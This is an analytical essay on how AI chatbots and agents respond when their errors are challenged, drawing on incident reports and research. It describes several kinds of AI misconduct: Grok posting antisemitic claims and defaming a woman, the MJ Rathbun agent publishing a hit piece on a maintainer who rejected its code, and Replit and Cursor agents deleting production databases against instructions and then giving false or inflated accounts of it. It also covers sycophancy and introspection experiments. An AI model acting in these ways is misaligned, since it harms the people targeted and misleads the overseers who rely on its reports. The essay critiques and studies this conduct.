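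Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o had both faults. OpenAI's o1-preview also held too firmly to answers it could see, but the researchers couldn't get the probabilities they needed to check how it weighted advice. None of these models is recent, and a polite adviser with a stated accuracy is very different from an angry thread on X. Kumaran and colleagues doubt that sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want, fully explains the results. A sycophantic model should overrate agreement as well as disagreement, but Gemma barely overrated agreement.

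If the pattern holds for public chatbots, a bot may stubbornly defend its post when someone challenges it in a reply, but give in too easily when the challenge comes in a new thread. Sending a disputed post to a fresh instance would then solve only part of the problem. The fresh instance would have no authorship to make it stubborn, but it would still be oversensitive to disagreement. In the hidden condition, Gemma gave in to 85% of contrary advice.

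The fresh instance should therefore receive the evidence without being told that people are angry. *Challenging the Evaluator* supports presenting the two positions side by side and asking the model to judge between them. This arrangement had the highest correction rate, 24.6%. The most persuasive style of rebuttal had a rate of 17.1%, because it also led models to abandon too many right answers.

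### Suspending a claim that is probably true

The bot can't decide what to do about the councillor from probability alone. After the bare objection, it is still 82% sure that he paid a fine for fraud, so it would be odd for it to announce that he didn't. But there is an 18% chance that it is defaming him.

Suppose that leaving a false accusation up does ten times as much harm as temporarily suspending a true one. If the bot is 82% confident that its accusation is true, the expected harm is 0.18 × 10 = 1.8 for leaving it up and 0.82 × 1 = 0.82 for suspending it. The bot should therefore flag the accusation as under review, even though it is probably true.

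In general, if *p* is the probability that the claim is true and a false claim left standing costs *k* times as much as a true one suspended, the bot should suspend the claim when

*k*(1 − *p*) > *p*, which is the same as *p* < *k* ÷ (*k* + 1)

When *k* is 10, the threshold is about 91%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they may be for the spelling of "seventeen", the threshold is 50%.

In the example, the bot was only 90% sure when it posted, which is below the 91% threshold. Under this rule, it should not have made the accusation as a flat statement, and the objection only gave it a second chance to notice that. A deployer should therefore apply the rule before the bot posts, rather than waiting for complaints.

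To flag an accusation accurately without retracting it, the bot would tell readers that someone has disputed it, that the bot has not established whether it is true, and that they shouldn't rely on it in the meantime. The bot should say the accusation is "under review" only if that is true. The instance that writes those words normally stops running once it has replied, so no review will happen unless the deployer has arranged for a person or another program to do it.

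### Crowds that want a true statement gone

This rule seems to make it easy to suppress a true accusation. Suppose the councillor did commit fraud and the bot is 95% sure of it. A single bare objection from one of his friends, with a ratio of 2, would lower that to 90.5%, just under the threshold.

A thousand supporters repeating one denial supply only one piece of evidence, so they should move the bot no further than the first objector did. The ratio of 2 assumes that people object twice as often to false posts as to true ones, which is unlikely where one side objects to everything unfavourable. If the councillor's supporters would dispute 95% of false accusations against him and 90% of true ones, the ratio is only about 1.06, and the bot should remain almost 95% confident that its accusation is true. Honest complainants in such a pile-on also lose some credibility, but they can recover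 it by producing a source.

More importantly, suspending the post should trigger a check, and the suspension should end when the check does. Say the check turns up a court record that is 50 times as likely to exist if the accusation is true as if it is false. The bot's confidence rises from 90.5% to 99.8%, and the post goes back up. To suspend it again, the councillor's friends would need a challenge with a likelihood ratio of nearly 50, about as strong as a checked source. They have kept the post down briefly, and the accusation is now better supported than before.

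The reply works less well when no record exists or when checking takes weeks, because a temporary suspension can outlast the public's interest. A pressure campaign may also seek only delay, for instance on the eve of an election. In such cases suspending a true statement does more harm than the rule assumed, so *k* should be smaller and the bot should be slower to suspend. Determined groups can also forge documents, and a new forgery every day would keep the checkers busy. The deployer could refuse to suspend a claim a second time until it has examined the new material, though this would leave some false claims up for longer.

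A crowd has another advantage because the bot answers each person separately. A hundred people get a hundred chances to make it give way, and they need only one success for a screenshot. If a bot gave way 12.3% of the time, like the weakest model in the Arizona study, and its replies were independent, at least one success in a hundred attempts would be practically certain. Even at the best model's rate of 0.08%, the chance would be about 8%. The deployer can remove most of this advantage by having the claim judged once, storing the verdict with its evidence, and giving it to every instance that has to answer. The deployer would then reopen the case only for new evidence, not for another copy of a screenshot that had already been considered.

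### Corrections that readers miss

A chatbot can weigh a challenge properly and still leave readers with the wrong idea. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respond in five languages when a request for information contains a false statement. In some prompts a student asked for help studying for an exam, and in others a professor asked for academic papers. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their responses. But 29.4% of all responses, and 60.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, mixed pushback with praise or agreement. In these mixed responses, agreement usually came first. Typical phrases included "excellent and insightful" for praise and "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" for pushback.

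The researchers then asked 300 English, German and Chinese speakers to rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's response. For English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably improved their ratings. Even after explicit refutation, 46.7% of the English speakers' ratings and 43.8% of the German speakers' marked the false statement as inaccurate. After indirect pushback, both figures were below 29%.

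The responses averaged almost 47 lines, with pushback in only two or three of them, so a correction should be easier to find in a short post on X. But the participants, unlike people scrolling through an argument, were paid to read carefully. A bot with good reason to stand by its post should say early that the challenger's claim is false and give the evidence. A polite phrase like "You raise an excellent point" looks like a concession in a screenshot. Being equally blunt also helps when the bot is wrong.

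Starting a response with "Wait a minute" made models push back more often, but it also made them reject some true statements. No single style of correction worked for everyone. Among Chinese speakers, the only responses that significantly changed people's ratings began with agreement and then pushed back indirectly. The Chinese speakers also reported more education than the other participants, so language may not explain the difference. Still, a deployer would be unwise to assume that wording tested in English will work in other languages.

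## How persona and earlier posts push a model to defend itself

A language model continues the text in front of it, so when the instance replying in a thread can see that the bot has already been defiant there, further defiance is likely. A fresh instance that receives only the disputed post and the evidence against it has no earlier replies to stay consistent with. This problem is different from the leniency models show when they rate their own work. A model could judge a post correctly and still write a sneering defence of it, because threads like that usually continue with more sneering.

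In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger thezvi describes this as a loop. Once a model has produced statements of a certain kind, it predicts what a source of such statements would produce next, and "that gets super ugly".

Some made-up numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose a bot's training has left it with two characters it might play. When someone proves it wrong, the candid character admits the mistake 80% of the time and the combative one 5% of the time. At the start of a thread, the bot is 95% likely to play the candid character, so:

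Chance of an admission = 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 76%

Now suppose the bot has already posted two defiant replies, each ten times as likely to come from the combative character. The odds in favour of the candid character fall from 19:1 to 19:100, a probability of about 16%, so:

Chance of an admission = 0.16 × 0.80 + 0.84 × 0.05 ≈ 17%

The challenger's proof is as good as before. If the bot did admit the mistake, that would undo much of the damage and raise the chance of its admitting the next one to about 61%, because the candid character is 16 times as likely to make an admission.

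The example is simplified in that the model chooses between two fixed characters. A real model's persona, the character it presents, comes from its training and instructions as well as the conversation, and it can change gradually. The example still shows why a bot's first replies to a complaint matter so much.

### Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 4 July 2025, Musk said that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". An update that weekend included an instruction telling Grok that it could make "politically incorrect" claims if it had good evidence for them, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

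thezvi reproduces a thread from around that time in which Grok's answers got steadily worse. A user asked what it is that spoils films "once you know", and Grok replied with complaints about propaganda and "anti-white stereotypes". A second user asked whether this was true. Grok could have taken it back at that point, but it replied that "extensive critiques" substantiated the claim. A third asked whether a particular group was behind it, and Grok named Jewish executives. Each answer treated the previous one as settled. thezvi warns that people share the worst examples and that posts can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything Grok received.

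On 8 July, Grok said a woman in a screenshot was "Cindy Steinberg". It accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in recent Texas floods and added an antisemitic insinuation about the surname. NPR found what appeared to be the source video on TikTok, posted in 2021, four years before the floods.

CBS News reports how Grok answered people who objected. When users asked what the remark about the surname meant, Grok spelled out the stereotype. When another user asked which historical figure should deal with the supposed problem, Grok chose Hitler, then defended the choice in a post that began "Yeah, I said it." It told other critics that "truth ain't always comfy".

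In that last reply, the bot treats a reader's being upset by its post as a sign that it has told the truth. Grok treated the prospect of correction in the same way. "Haha, if Musk mindwipes me tonight, at least I'll die based," it wrote, in a post quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025). ("Based" is internet slang for being unashamed of unpopular opinions.) A persona like this is very hard to correct from inside the thread, because it takes both criticism and punishment as confirmation that it is right.

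Several users also pointed out that Grok had the wrong person. It admitted this several times but kept making antisemitic comments about Steinberg, sometimes in the same conversation. In the two-character example, an admission makes the next one more likely, but Grok's relapses suggest that a single admission may not be enough to change the course of a thread. This is perhaps because the instructions and the hostile posts remain in the context for the model's next reply.

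Grok eventually changed its tone. PolitiFact reports that at around 6 pm eastern time, Grok called its earlier posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration" and condemned Nazism. According to xAI, the faulty update went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July and ran for 16 hours, so it ended at about 6 pm eastern on 8 July. The times are approximate, and Grok had made smaller admissions before, but the timing suggests that its tone changed because xAI changed Grok's instructions, not because users persuaded it.

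### xAI's explanation and a historian's objection

Four days after the posts, xAI published an apology and a technical account through Grok's own profile. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. The company blamed an update that had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. Its staff had run ablations, experiments in which researchers remove parts of a system to see which part causes a behaviour, and had traced the posts to three lines:

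- The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- The second told it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
- The third told it to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating what was already in the original post.

According to xAI, the second line led Grok to put "adhering to prior posts in the thread" ahead of responding responsibly, so it reinforced whatever hate speech users had introduced. The other two lines probably made it harder for Grok to admit fault, though xAI doesn't say so. Someone who objects to an antisemitic post looks much like the people Grok was told not to be afraid to offend. A proper retraction is also rather dull, and it has to repeat what the original post claimed, which the third line discouraged.

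Angus Johnston, a historian who reviewed Grok's posts, rejected the company's explanation. Samaa TV quotes him as saying that one of the most widely shared examples was "initiated by Grok with no previous bigoted posting in the thread", and that multiple users pushed back "to no avail". If Grok was copying the tone of the thread, someone else should have set that tone first, and the users' objections should have made Grok milder.

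xAI could answer the first of these points. Grok also reads posts from elsewhere on X, and users told it that it seemed to be taking information from far-right troll accounts. An observer whom thezvi quotes noticed that two days earlier xAI had removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and search results. The bigotry may therefore have come from outside the thread.

It is harder to explain why the objections had no effect. Grok stayed consistent with its own posts and didn't take on the tone of the objectors, whose posts were also in the thread. This would be expected if a model gives extra weight to the character already established in its own posts. xAI's statement mentions only "user-triggered leanings", not leanings the bot had introduced itself. However, Johnston's example is a single thread, and outsiders can't see everything Grok received.

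There are other reasons to treat xAI's account with caution. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that the line about offending people does not appear in xAI's published history of its system prompts, so outsiders couldn't use that record to repeat the company's experiments. On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July, as Maginative (2025) reports, he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", although xAI had just stated that the fault was independent of the underlying model. thezvi doubted that the "politically incorrect" line could have had such a large effect on its own, and suspected that xAI had also fine-tuned the model.

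The best evidence for xAI's account is that the private version of Grok, which people use in a separate tab, reportedly did not behave like this. If both versions ran on the same model, the public bot's setup must have caused much of the difference. The instructions probably started the behavior, and Grok's earlier posts probably helped to keep it going.

A deployer can act on this without knowing the exact cause. If it instructs a bot to match the tone of a thread, it can add an exception for complaints about the bot itself. Before the model drafts an answer, the deployer can also replace the bot's defiant replies in the context with a neutral summary of what they claimed. The context would still include what the model had to answer for, but the model would no longer be continuing a rant.

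### An agent told not to stand down

A thread affects only the replies in it, whereas a written persona affects every conversation the model has. In February 2026, an AI agent with such a persona attacked a programmer who had turned down its work. An agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as editing files and publishing posts, with little supervision. This one called itself MJ Rathbun and used the name crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run their own agents.

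The agent submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Willison (2026) explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project had labelled the task a "Good first issue". Matplotlib reserves some of these tasks for new contributors to learn on. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, closed the submission.

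On 11 February, the agent published an article about Shambaugh and posted the link under the closed submission, adding "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." Shambaugh reproduces part of the article in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent had searched the internet for personal information about him, and it claimed that its code had "threatened him" and made him wonder "what's my value?" The blogger DeepakNess quotes the agent's complaint that matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from Shambaugh but refused its 36% speed-up.

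The agent may well have been right about the code. But it had no evidence about Shambaugh's feelings, and the project's policy was enough to explain his decision. In the article, the agent argued as if good code proved that anyone who refused it had a bad motive.

crabby-rathbun (2026) escalated the dispute in a follow-up post, *Two Hours of War*, accusing people who block AI contributions of protecting "their ego". It planned to monitor whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down", consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

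Shambaugh replied patiently on GitHub that speed was only one of the project's goals and that closing the submission followed its policy. The story then spread on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where some people doubted that an agent had done all this by itself. Within an hour or two, somebody had created a cryptocurrency named after the agent. People also criticized the agent under its submission, and it published an apology called *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, in which it wrote that it was "de‑escalating" and would do better at reading project policies. But it left the article about Shambaugh online and kept submitting code to other projects.

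The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called it a "social experiment". The operator claimed to have sent the agent mostly replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and not to have read the article before it appeared. When the agent reported the criticism, the operator answered "you should act more professional", so it is unclear whether the agent apologised because it had considered the criticism or because its operator had reprimanded it.

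The operator also released the agent's personality file, SOUL.md, which Shambaugh prints in full. It begins by calling the agent important and a "scientific programming God". It includes instructions to have strong opinions, avoid hedging and not be "an asshole". One paragraph includes "Don't stand down", "If you're right, you're right!" and an instruction not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate you". Shambaugh is struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains no instruction to hurt anyone and none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safety training.

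"If you're right" is a weak safeguard because the agent has to decide whether it is right, and models often treat their own wrong answers as true while they are writing. The instruction applies just as strongly when the agent is mistaken. The file has no instruction for when someone shows that the agent is wrong. It also describes opposition as bullying, which encourages the agent to read a routine rejection as an attack.

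All this matters much less if a human wrote the article or ordered it. Shambaugh gives his own odds:

| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence he cites |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted on its own | 75% | It researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could, and the operator's prose looks quite different |
| The operator directed or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could message the agent throughout and waited six days to come forward |
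| A human posed as an AI | 5% | Nobody had seen such an attack before, and people do pose as bots elsewhere |

He also charted the agent's activity on GitHub. It worked for 59 hours without a long break and published the article eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't rule out a message from the operator at the crucial moment. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but noted that it is very easy to prompt a bot to do this. The operator's statement contains the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", though the surrounding sentences suggest that a "not" is missing.

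Shambaugh estimates a one in four chance that a person was behind the article, in which case the persona file explains little. Even if the agent acted alone, nobody can tell how much "Don't stand down" contributed, because the file had many other lines and the operator switched between models from several companies. The case does show that a fairly mild persona file does not guarantee mild behaviour, which would be worth knowing even if the agent were much less likely to have acted alone.

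The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" had entered the file. OpenClaw's standard file includes an invitation for the agent to revise its own description, and this one ended "This file is yours to evolve." According to the file, the agent would "wake up fresh" in each session, and these files were its memory. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely wrote some lines and the agent added or changed others. If the agent added "Don't stand down" after an earlier argument, it turned its defiance in one conversation into an instruction for all later ones. An operator can prevent this by making the file read-only, or at least by reviewing every change.

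### What Grok read about itself

A model can also pick up a persona from what people have written about it. Grok 4 searched the web for its surname and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Grok 4 Heavy gave its surname as "Hitler", and a user quoted by TechIssuesToday (2025) wrote that people had replicated this repeatedly. Grok's earlier posts had led to news stories and jokes, and the newer model treated these as information about itself.

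The company found a related fault at the same time. When users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what Musk or xAI had said so it could align itself with the company. A user who asked Grok what it thought of its own antisemitic posts might therefore have got something close to a company statement, presented as Grok's own judgement.

xAI changed the system prompt in two ways, as Willison records. One new line required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". This is a good instruction for a bot under challenge. It means that an earlier post has no authority merely because Grok wrote it, so the model is free to disagree with it.

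The other change, the instruction to distrust outside sources about Grok, also told it to "represent the identity you already know". But a model's information about itself comes largely from training that ended before the disputed post appeared. If that information describes it only as a truth-seeking assistant, the model is likely to treat the accusation as implausible. Grok was already prone to denial before xAI added the line. Engadget's *Elon Musk is trying to blame Grok's Nazi rants* (2025) reports that on 8 July the web version at first denied that Grok had posted "Heil Hitler". The Intercept (2025) reports that over the following days Grok told users the whole incident had never happened.

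It would be better to separate the bot's character from its record. Grok shouldn't search the web to learn what its values are, since anyone can start a meme about them. But it should look up what it has posted, by searching or, preferably, by checking a log that the deployer keeps.

Text about an AI's misbehaviour may also reach later models through their training data. The surname episode is not evidence of this, since the model found the meme by searching. Researchers have found that a model trained to give harmful answers in one area, such as insecure code, may start giving them in unrelated areas. They call this emergent misalignment, and thezvi considered it a possible contributor to Grok's behaviour in July. Those models learned from examples of bad behaviour, though, and a news report condemning it could have a different effect or none. Developers have more reason to worry about fine-tuning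 a bot on its own public threads. If the threads include many replies in which it defends a falsehood, the model may learn to be defensive in general.

### What should survive criticism

When xAI switched Grok's public replies back on, some users wanted the old persona back. One complained that the company had lobotomised the bot. Engadget reports that Grok answered, "Nah, we fixed a bug", and told another user that MechaHitler had been "a bug-induced nightmare". Giving way would have been a serious mistake, however many users asked for it, because a bot whose opposition to Nazism depended on the mood of the users in a thread would be useless and rather dangerous.

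It is good for a model's values to stay the same under criticism, but it should be willing to drop particular claims. After the rejection, MJ Rathbun could have kept the value "People should judge code on its quality", but it should have dropped the claim "Shambaugh closed my submission because he felt threatened" as soon as somebody pointed to the policy. The instruction "Don't stand down" covers both, so the agent defended its guess about Shambaugh's motive as if it were a principle.

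A model can admit faults without weakening its values. If it infers its character from its own output, a reply such as "I praised Hitler" may seem to imply that it is the kind of AI that praises Hitler. But when it calls the post wrong, it applies a standard that the post failed to meet. If Grok admits that it accused an innocent woman, for example, it relies on the view that false accusations are bad. The admission is evidence that Grok broke its standard, but it gives no reason to think that the standard is mistaken.

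The wording matters for the same reason. If the model writes "I posted that, it was false, and I shouldn't have accused anyone without evidence," it has a candid character to continue in the rest of the thread. "I'm a terrible AI" gives it a bad character to continue, and a joke about "dying based" continues the combative one. In its guidance for Claude models, Anthropic asks them to be psychologically secure, which includes being able to own a mistake without treating it as a threat to their identity.

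A model's false posts count against its claim to be honest, though not against the claim that honesty matters. After the Gaza photographs, Grok should not have reassured people that it does not spread fake news. It could have said that it tries to be accurate but had failed twice in a week, which is less flattering but much more useful to a reader deciding whether to trust its next answer.

Stability isn't a virtue in a model whose values are bad. If xAI had deliberately given Grok the persona it showed in July 2025, the objectors would have been right to attack its values as well as its claims. A bot probably shouldn't change its values because of an argument on X, since the next crowd could change them again. It can still stop posting, tell people that their objection concerns the company's instructions, which only the company can change, and pass the complaint on if the company has given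 it a way to do so.

Whoever writes a persona file could replace "Don't stand down" with more exact instructions, such as "Keep to your values when people press you. When someone disputes a fact, check it, and withdraw your claim if you were wrong. Never guess at a critic's motives in public." The rest of the file would still influence the agent, and one that is also told it is a god of programming may be less likely to check.

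## Why a model's account of its own mistake is unreliable

When people ask a model why it made a mistake, it often has to guess at its own motives, as MJ Rathbun guessed at Shambaugh's. A full answer would require several kinds of information, and a chatbot normally has only some of them.

| Question | What would answer it | Does the chatbot have it? |
|---|---|---|
| What did it do? | A log of its posts, commands and their results | Only the part in its context |
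| What led to that step? | Its written reasoning and hidden states at the time | Sometimes, within the same conversation |
| Why does it tend to do this? | Records of its training and testing | No |
| What had changed around it? | The deployer's updates, new instructions and moderation decisions | Only if someone has published them or put them in the context |

While a conversation continues, the model can still use the hidden states it computed for the earlier text. A new instance that receives only a screenshot doesn't have them. It has to work out why someone might have written those words, which it could do equally well if a stranger had written them.

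Models usually answer anyway. People do this too, and psychologists call it confabulation when someone gives a plausible explanation without access to the real cause. In a well-known experiment, researchers studied a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated to treat epilepsy. They showed a snowy scene to the right hemisphere and a chicken claw to the left, and the patient's left hand picked a picture of a shovel. The left hemisphere handles speech and hadn't seen the snow, so when the researchers asked about the choice, the patient said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

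### The database that Replit's agent wrote off

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. On the ninth day, the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reports that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

Lemkin asked the agent what had happened, and part of its answer was easy to check. According to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), the agent confirmed that it had run a database command without asking, despite an instruction that read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". It also gave a reason. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes it as saying that it "panicked instead of thinking". A log can show which command the agent ran, but not whether anything like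 panic came before it.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back, because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, and it worked. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback includes "any database changes".

Lemkin asked why the agent had lied. He had reason to be suspicious, since LatestLY reports that the agent had also invented 4,000 users. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave a simpler explanation for the rollback claim, saying that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". If so, it lacked the information and answered as if it had it.

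The errors in the agent's account mostly made it look worse. It said it had destroyed "months of work", though Lemkin had been using the tool for nine days (some of the data may have been older). When someone prompted it to score the disaster, it chose 95 out of 100, though the data turned out to be recoverable. People tend to believe a human confession because few of us invent things that damage us. An agent doesn't risk its job or reputation by confessing, so we have little reason to believe its account just because it is unflattering. Lemkin could have lost his data because of the false part of the confession. He told Fortune that he would have challenged it had he known what he knows now.

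### Grok explains its suspension

X suspended Grok's account on 11 August 2025, for less than half an hour according to users cited by Gizmodo. When the account came back, people asked Grok why it had been suspended. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* reports that Grok told some users it was suspended after accusing Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza, and that it also blamed technical bugs, X's rules on hateful conduct, and users who had flagged incorrect answers. BOOM found a post in French in which Grok blamed the suspension on American homicide statistics by race that it had quoted.

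Gizmodo quotes one reply that denied the suspension: "I'm fully operational and unsuspended on X." The denial shows how little information each instance had. A suspended account can't post, so every instance that answers the question finds the account working normally. The reason for the suspension would have been in X's moderation records, and nothing suggests that Grok could read them.

Grok gave an AFP reporter a much fuller story. It wrote that a July update had loosened its filters, which led it to speak bluntly about Gaza and trigger flags for hate speech. It added, "Musk and xAI are censoring me." xAI did change Grok's instructions in July, but Grok had no evidence for the rest. A journalist who received only this answer would have had what looked like an insider's coherent account of corporate censorship.

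Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and wrote that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended". He had an obvious interest in making the suspension sound trivial, and neither company gave an official explanation, so the cause is still unclear. But he was probably right about Grok. Several of its explanations could be true together, but it gave different people different ones and stated each confidently.

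Anyone can test a model's account of its own mistake by putting the same question to several fresh instances. If the answers differ, the model is probably guessing. Agreement is weaker evidence that the account is correct, because the instances share the same training and may find the same rumour when they search.

### ChatGPT's "admission"

Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old from Wisconsin with no previous diagnosis of mental illness, came to believe in 2025 that he had discovered how to travel faster than light. ChatGPT encouraged him, and in May he went into hospital twice with manic episodes. His mother, Dawn Gajdosik, found hundreds of pages of flattery in his chat log. Without mentioning his condition, she typed to ChatGPT, "please self-report what went wrong".

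The Wall Street Journal's *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse* (2025) quotes ChatGPT's reply that it had "failed to interrupt what could resemble a manic or dissociative episode" and had "blurred the line between imaginative role-play and reality". *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, a critique of the coverage, objects that ChatGPT had generated likely text by "the same process it uses to write a recipe or summarize an article" and had not admitted anything.

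That is a fair description of the process, but it doesn't make the self-report false. A summary of an article can be accurate, and ChatGPT apparently had the conversation available to summarise. The newspaper reviewed Irwin's chats from 1 May onwards, and they support the main charge. When he asked whether he was unwell, ChatGPT replied, "No. Not by any clinical standard." When his mother worried about him, it wrote, "She thought you were spiraling. You were ascending."

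The self-report explains much less about why ChatGPT behaved like this. The passages the newspaper quotes refer to a "higher duty" that ChatGPT failed to uphold. They contain nothing about how OpenAI had trained the model, although in April the company had announced it was withdrawing an update to GPT-4o for being too flattering. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, told the newspaper that fixing sycophancy was "being traded off against shipping new models", which is the sort of cause a model can't find by rereading a chat.

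Sycophancy may also have shaped the confession. ChatGPT had agreed with Gajdosik's son when he thought he had made a breakthrough. Gajdosik assumed in her request that something had gone wrong, and ChatGPT may have agreed with her too. In an extreme example, the AI Weirdness post *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* confronts ChatGPT with a supposed conversation from the previous month, in which the chatbot had urged a startup to hire a giraffe as its chief executive. It would have been fairer to ask what ChatGPT had done well in Irwin's log and what, if anything, it had done badly.

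Irwin has since used the self-report in a lawsuit against OpenAI. The suit describes the chatbot as having "admitted to multiple critical failures", according to *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (Steakin, 2025). It lists six, including "missing mental health support cues". Nearly all of them are claims about what happened in the chat, which a court can read for itself.

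### Words that a model did not choose

None of these cases can show whether a model ever has real access to its own reasons, because outsiders don't know what the reasons were. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this problem at Anthropic by planting the cause himself. One of his experiments is very close to confronting a chatbot about a post:

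1. He showed a Claude model a sentence, such as one about a clock ticking on a wall, and asked which word came to mind. He then filled in the model's reply for it, with an unrelated word such as "bread".
2. He asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. It usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.
3. He repeated the test with one change. While the model was reading the sentence, he steered its hidden states towards "bread", much as Yang and Jia steered their models towards "false". The model now often claimed that it had meant to say "bread", and made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

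When Lindsey applied the steering after the planted reply, he found no similar effect. So the model was using its hidden states from before the reply to judge whether the word was its own, which is a real form of self-knowledge. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly. But the reason the model gave for saying "bread" was false, because Lindsey had planted both the word and the thought. A model can therefore have some access to whether it intended an output and still confabulate its reason for it. An instance that sees only a screenshot of an old post doesn't have even that access.

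In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought" into it and asked whether it noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. If half of all trials contain an injection and every failure is a denial, a denial lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44% (0.8 ÷ 1.8). A model's assurance that nothing unusual influenced it is therefore very weak evidence, even when its positive reports are reliable.

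The public doesn't explain the experiment first, which makes a large difference. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 responses to an injection suggested real awareness. He also warns that the model may invent details even in successful trials. If a model correctly detects a thought about shouting and adds that it feels "overly intense", the experiment supports only the detection.

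Later experiments found similar limits. When researchers repeated the injection test on large open models, the models could often detect that something was wrong but not identify what it was, and they tended to guess common words such as "apple". Other researchers inserted answers into Claude Opus 4.5's replies that it would not have preferred. When asked, it detected the inserted answers in 9% to 35% of cases and never misidentified its own answers as inserted.

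A model that writes "I have no access to my internal states" may also be mistaken. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied that anyone had injected a concept, even though its hidden states contained a clear signal of the injection. The signal faded in the model's last layers, before it reached the answer. When the researchers gave the model accurate information about how introspection in AI works, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with hardly any more false alarms.

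### Is it worth asking?

Models' accounts of themselves are sometimes accurate. *How to Get an AI to Lie to You*, a post on the blog One Useful Thing, goes too far when it says that asking an AI how it reached an answer will "guarantee a lie". Opus 4.1 was usually right that it hadn't meant to say "bread". Lindsey also reviews experiments in which models trained to make risky choices then described themselves as risk-seeking. In others, researchers trained GPT-4o to weigh the features of each option in a particular way, and it could report the weights without seeing any of its choices. Further training made these reports more accurate, which is encouraging for developers trying to train models to confess.

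A model's account of its general habits may therefore be more reliable than its account of why it wrote a particular post. A statement like "I tend to agree with people too readily" could be informed self-knowledge, but an explanation like "I agreed with you on Tuesday because I wanted to protect your feelings" probably isn't.

Reasoning that a model wrote before it acted is better evidence than an explanation it writes afterwards, because the earlier reasoning can't be a response to the complaint. The earlier reasoning can still be incomplete. When researchers put hints about the answer into questions, models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

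An agent that can read its own logs can give a useful account of its mistake without introspecting. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent called Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds. The company's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself. He reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted under the name lifeof_jer, that the agent had listed the specific safety rules it broke.

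The Freedom of the Press Foundation quotes part of the agent's answer. A log can confirm the claim "I ran a destructive action without being asked." The claim "I guessed instead of verifying" is partly checkable, since a log would show whether the agent had looked anything up first. But "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it" is a claim about the agent's internal state, which a log can't confirm or refute.

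Comparing a log with a list of rules isn't introspection by Lindsey's definition, because another model or a person could do it just as well. This makes the agent's answer easier to check, but it also means the agent deserves no special authority for having been involved.

### What an honest explanation contains

A model explaining a mistake should keep apart what the record shows, what it infers from the record, and what it cannot know. The Replit agent's answer ran these together. If the log confirmed what the agent told Lemkin, a better answer would have been:

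> I ran "npm run db:push" during the code freeze, without your permission. The log shows that this deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies from the live database. Some of my queries had come back empty before that, so I may have treated the database as broken, but I'm guessing from the order of events. I can't tell you why I went against your instruction to make no more changes. I also don't know whether you can recover the data, because I don't have Replit's documentation on this. I suggest trying a rollback or asking Replit before you treat it as lost, and removing my access to the live database in the meantime.

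In the rewritten answer, the agent gives no score and doesn't mention panic. It asks Lemkin to remove its access because it had already ignored one instruction, so he would have little reason to trust its promise to behave.

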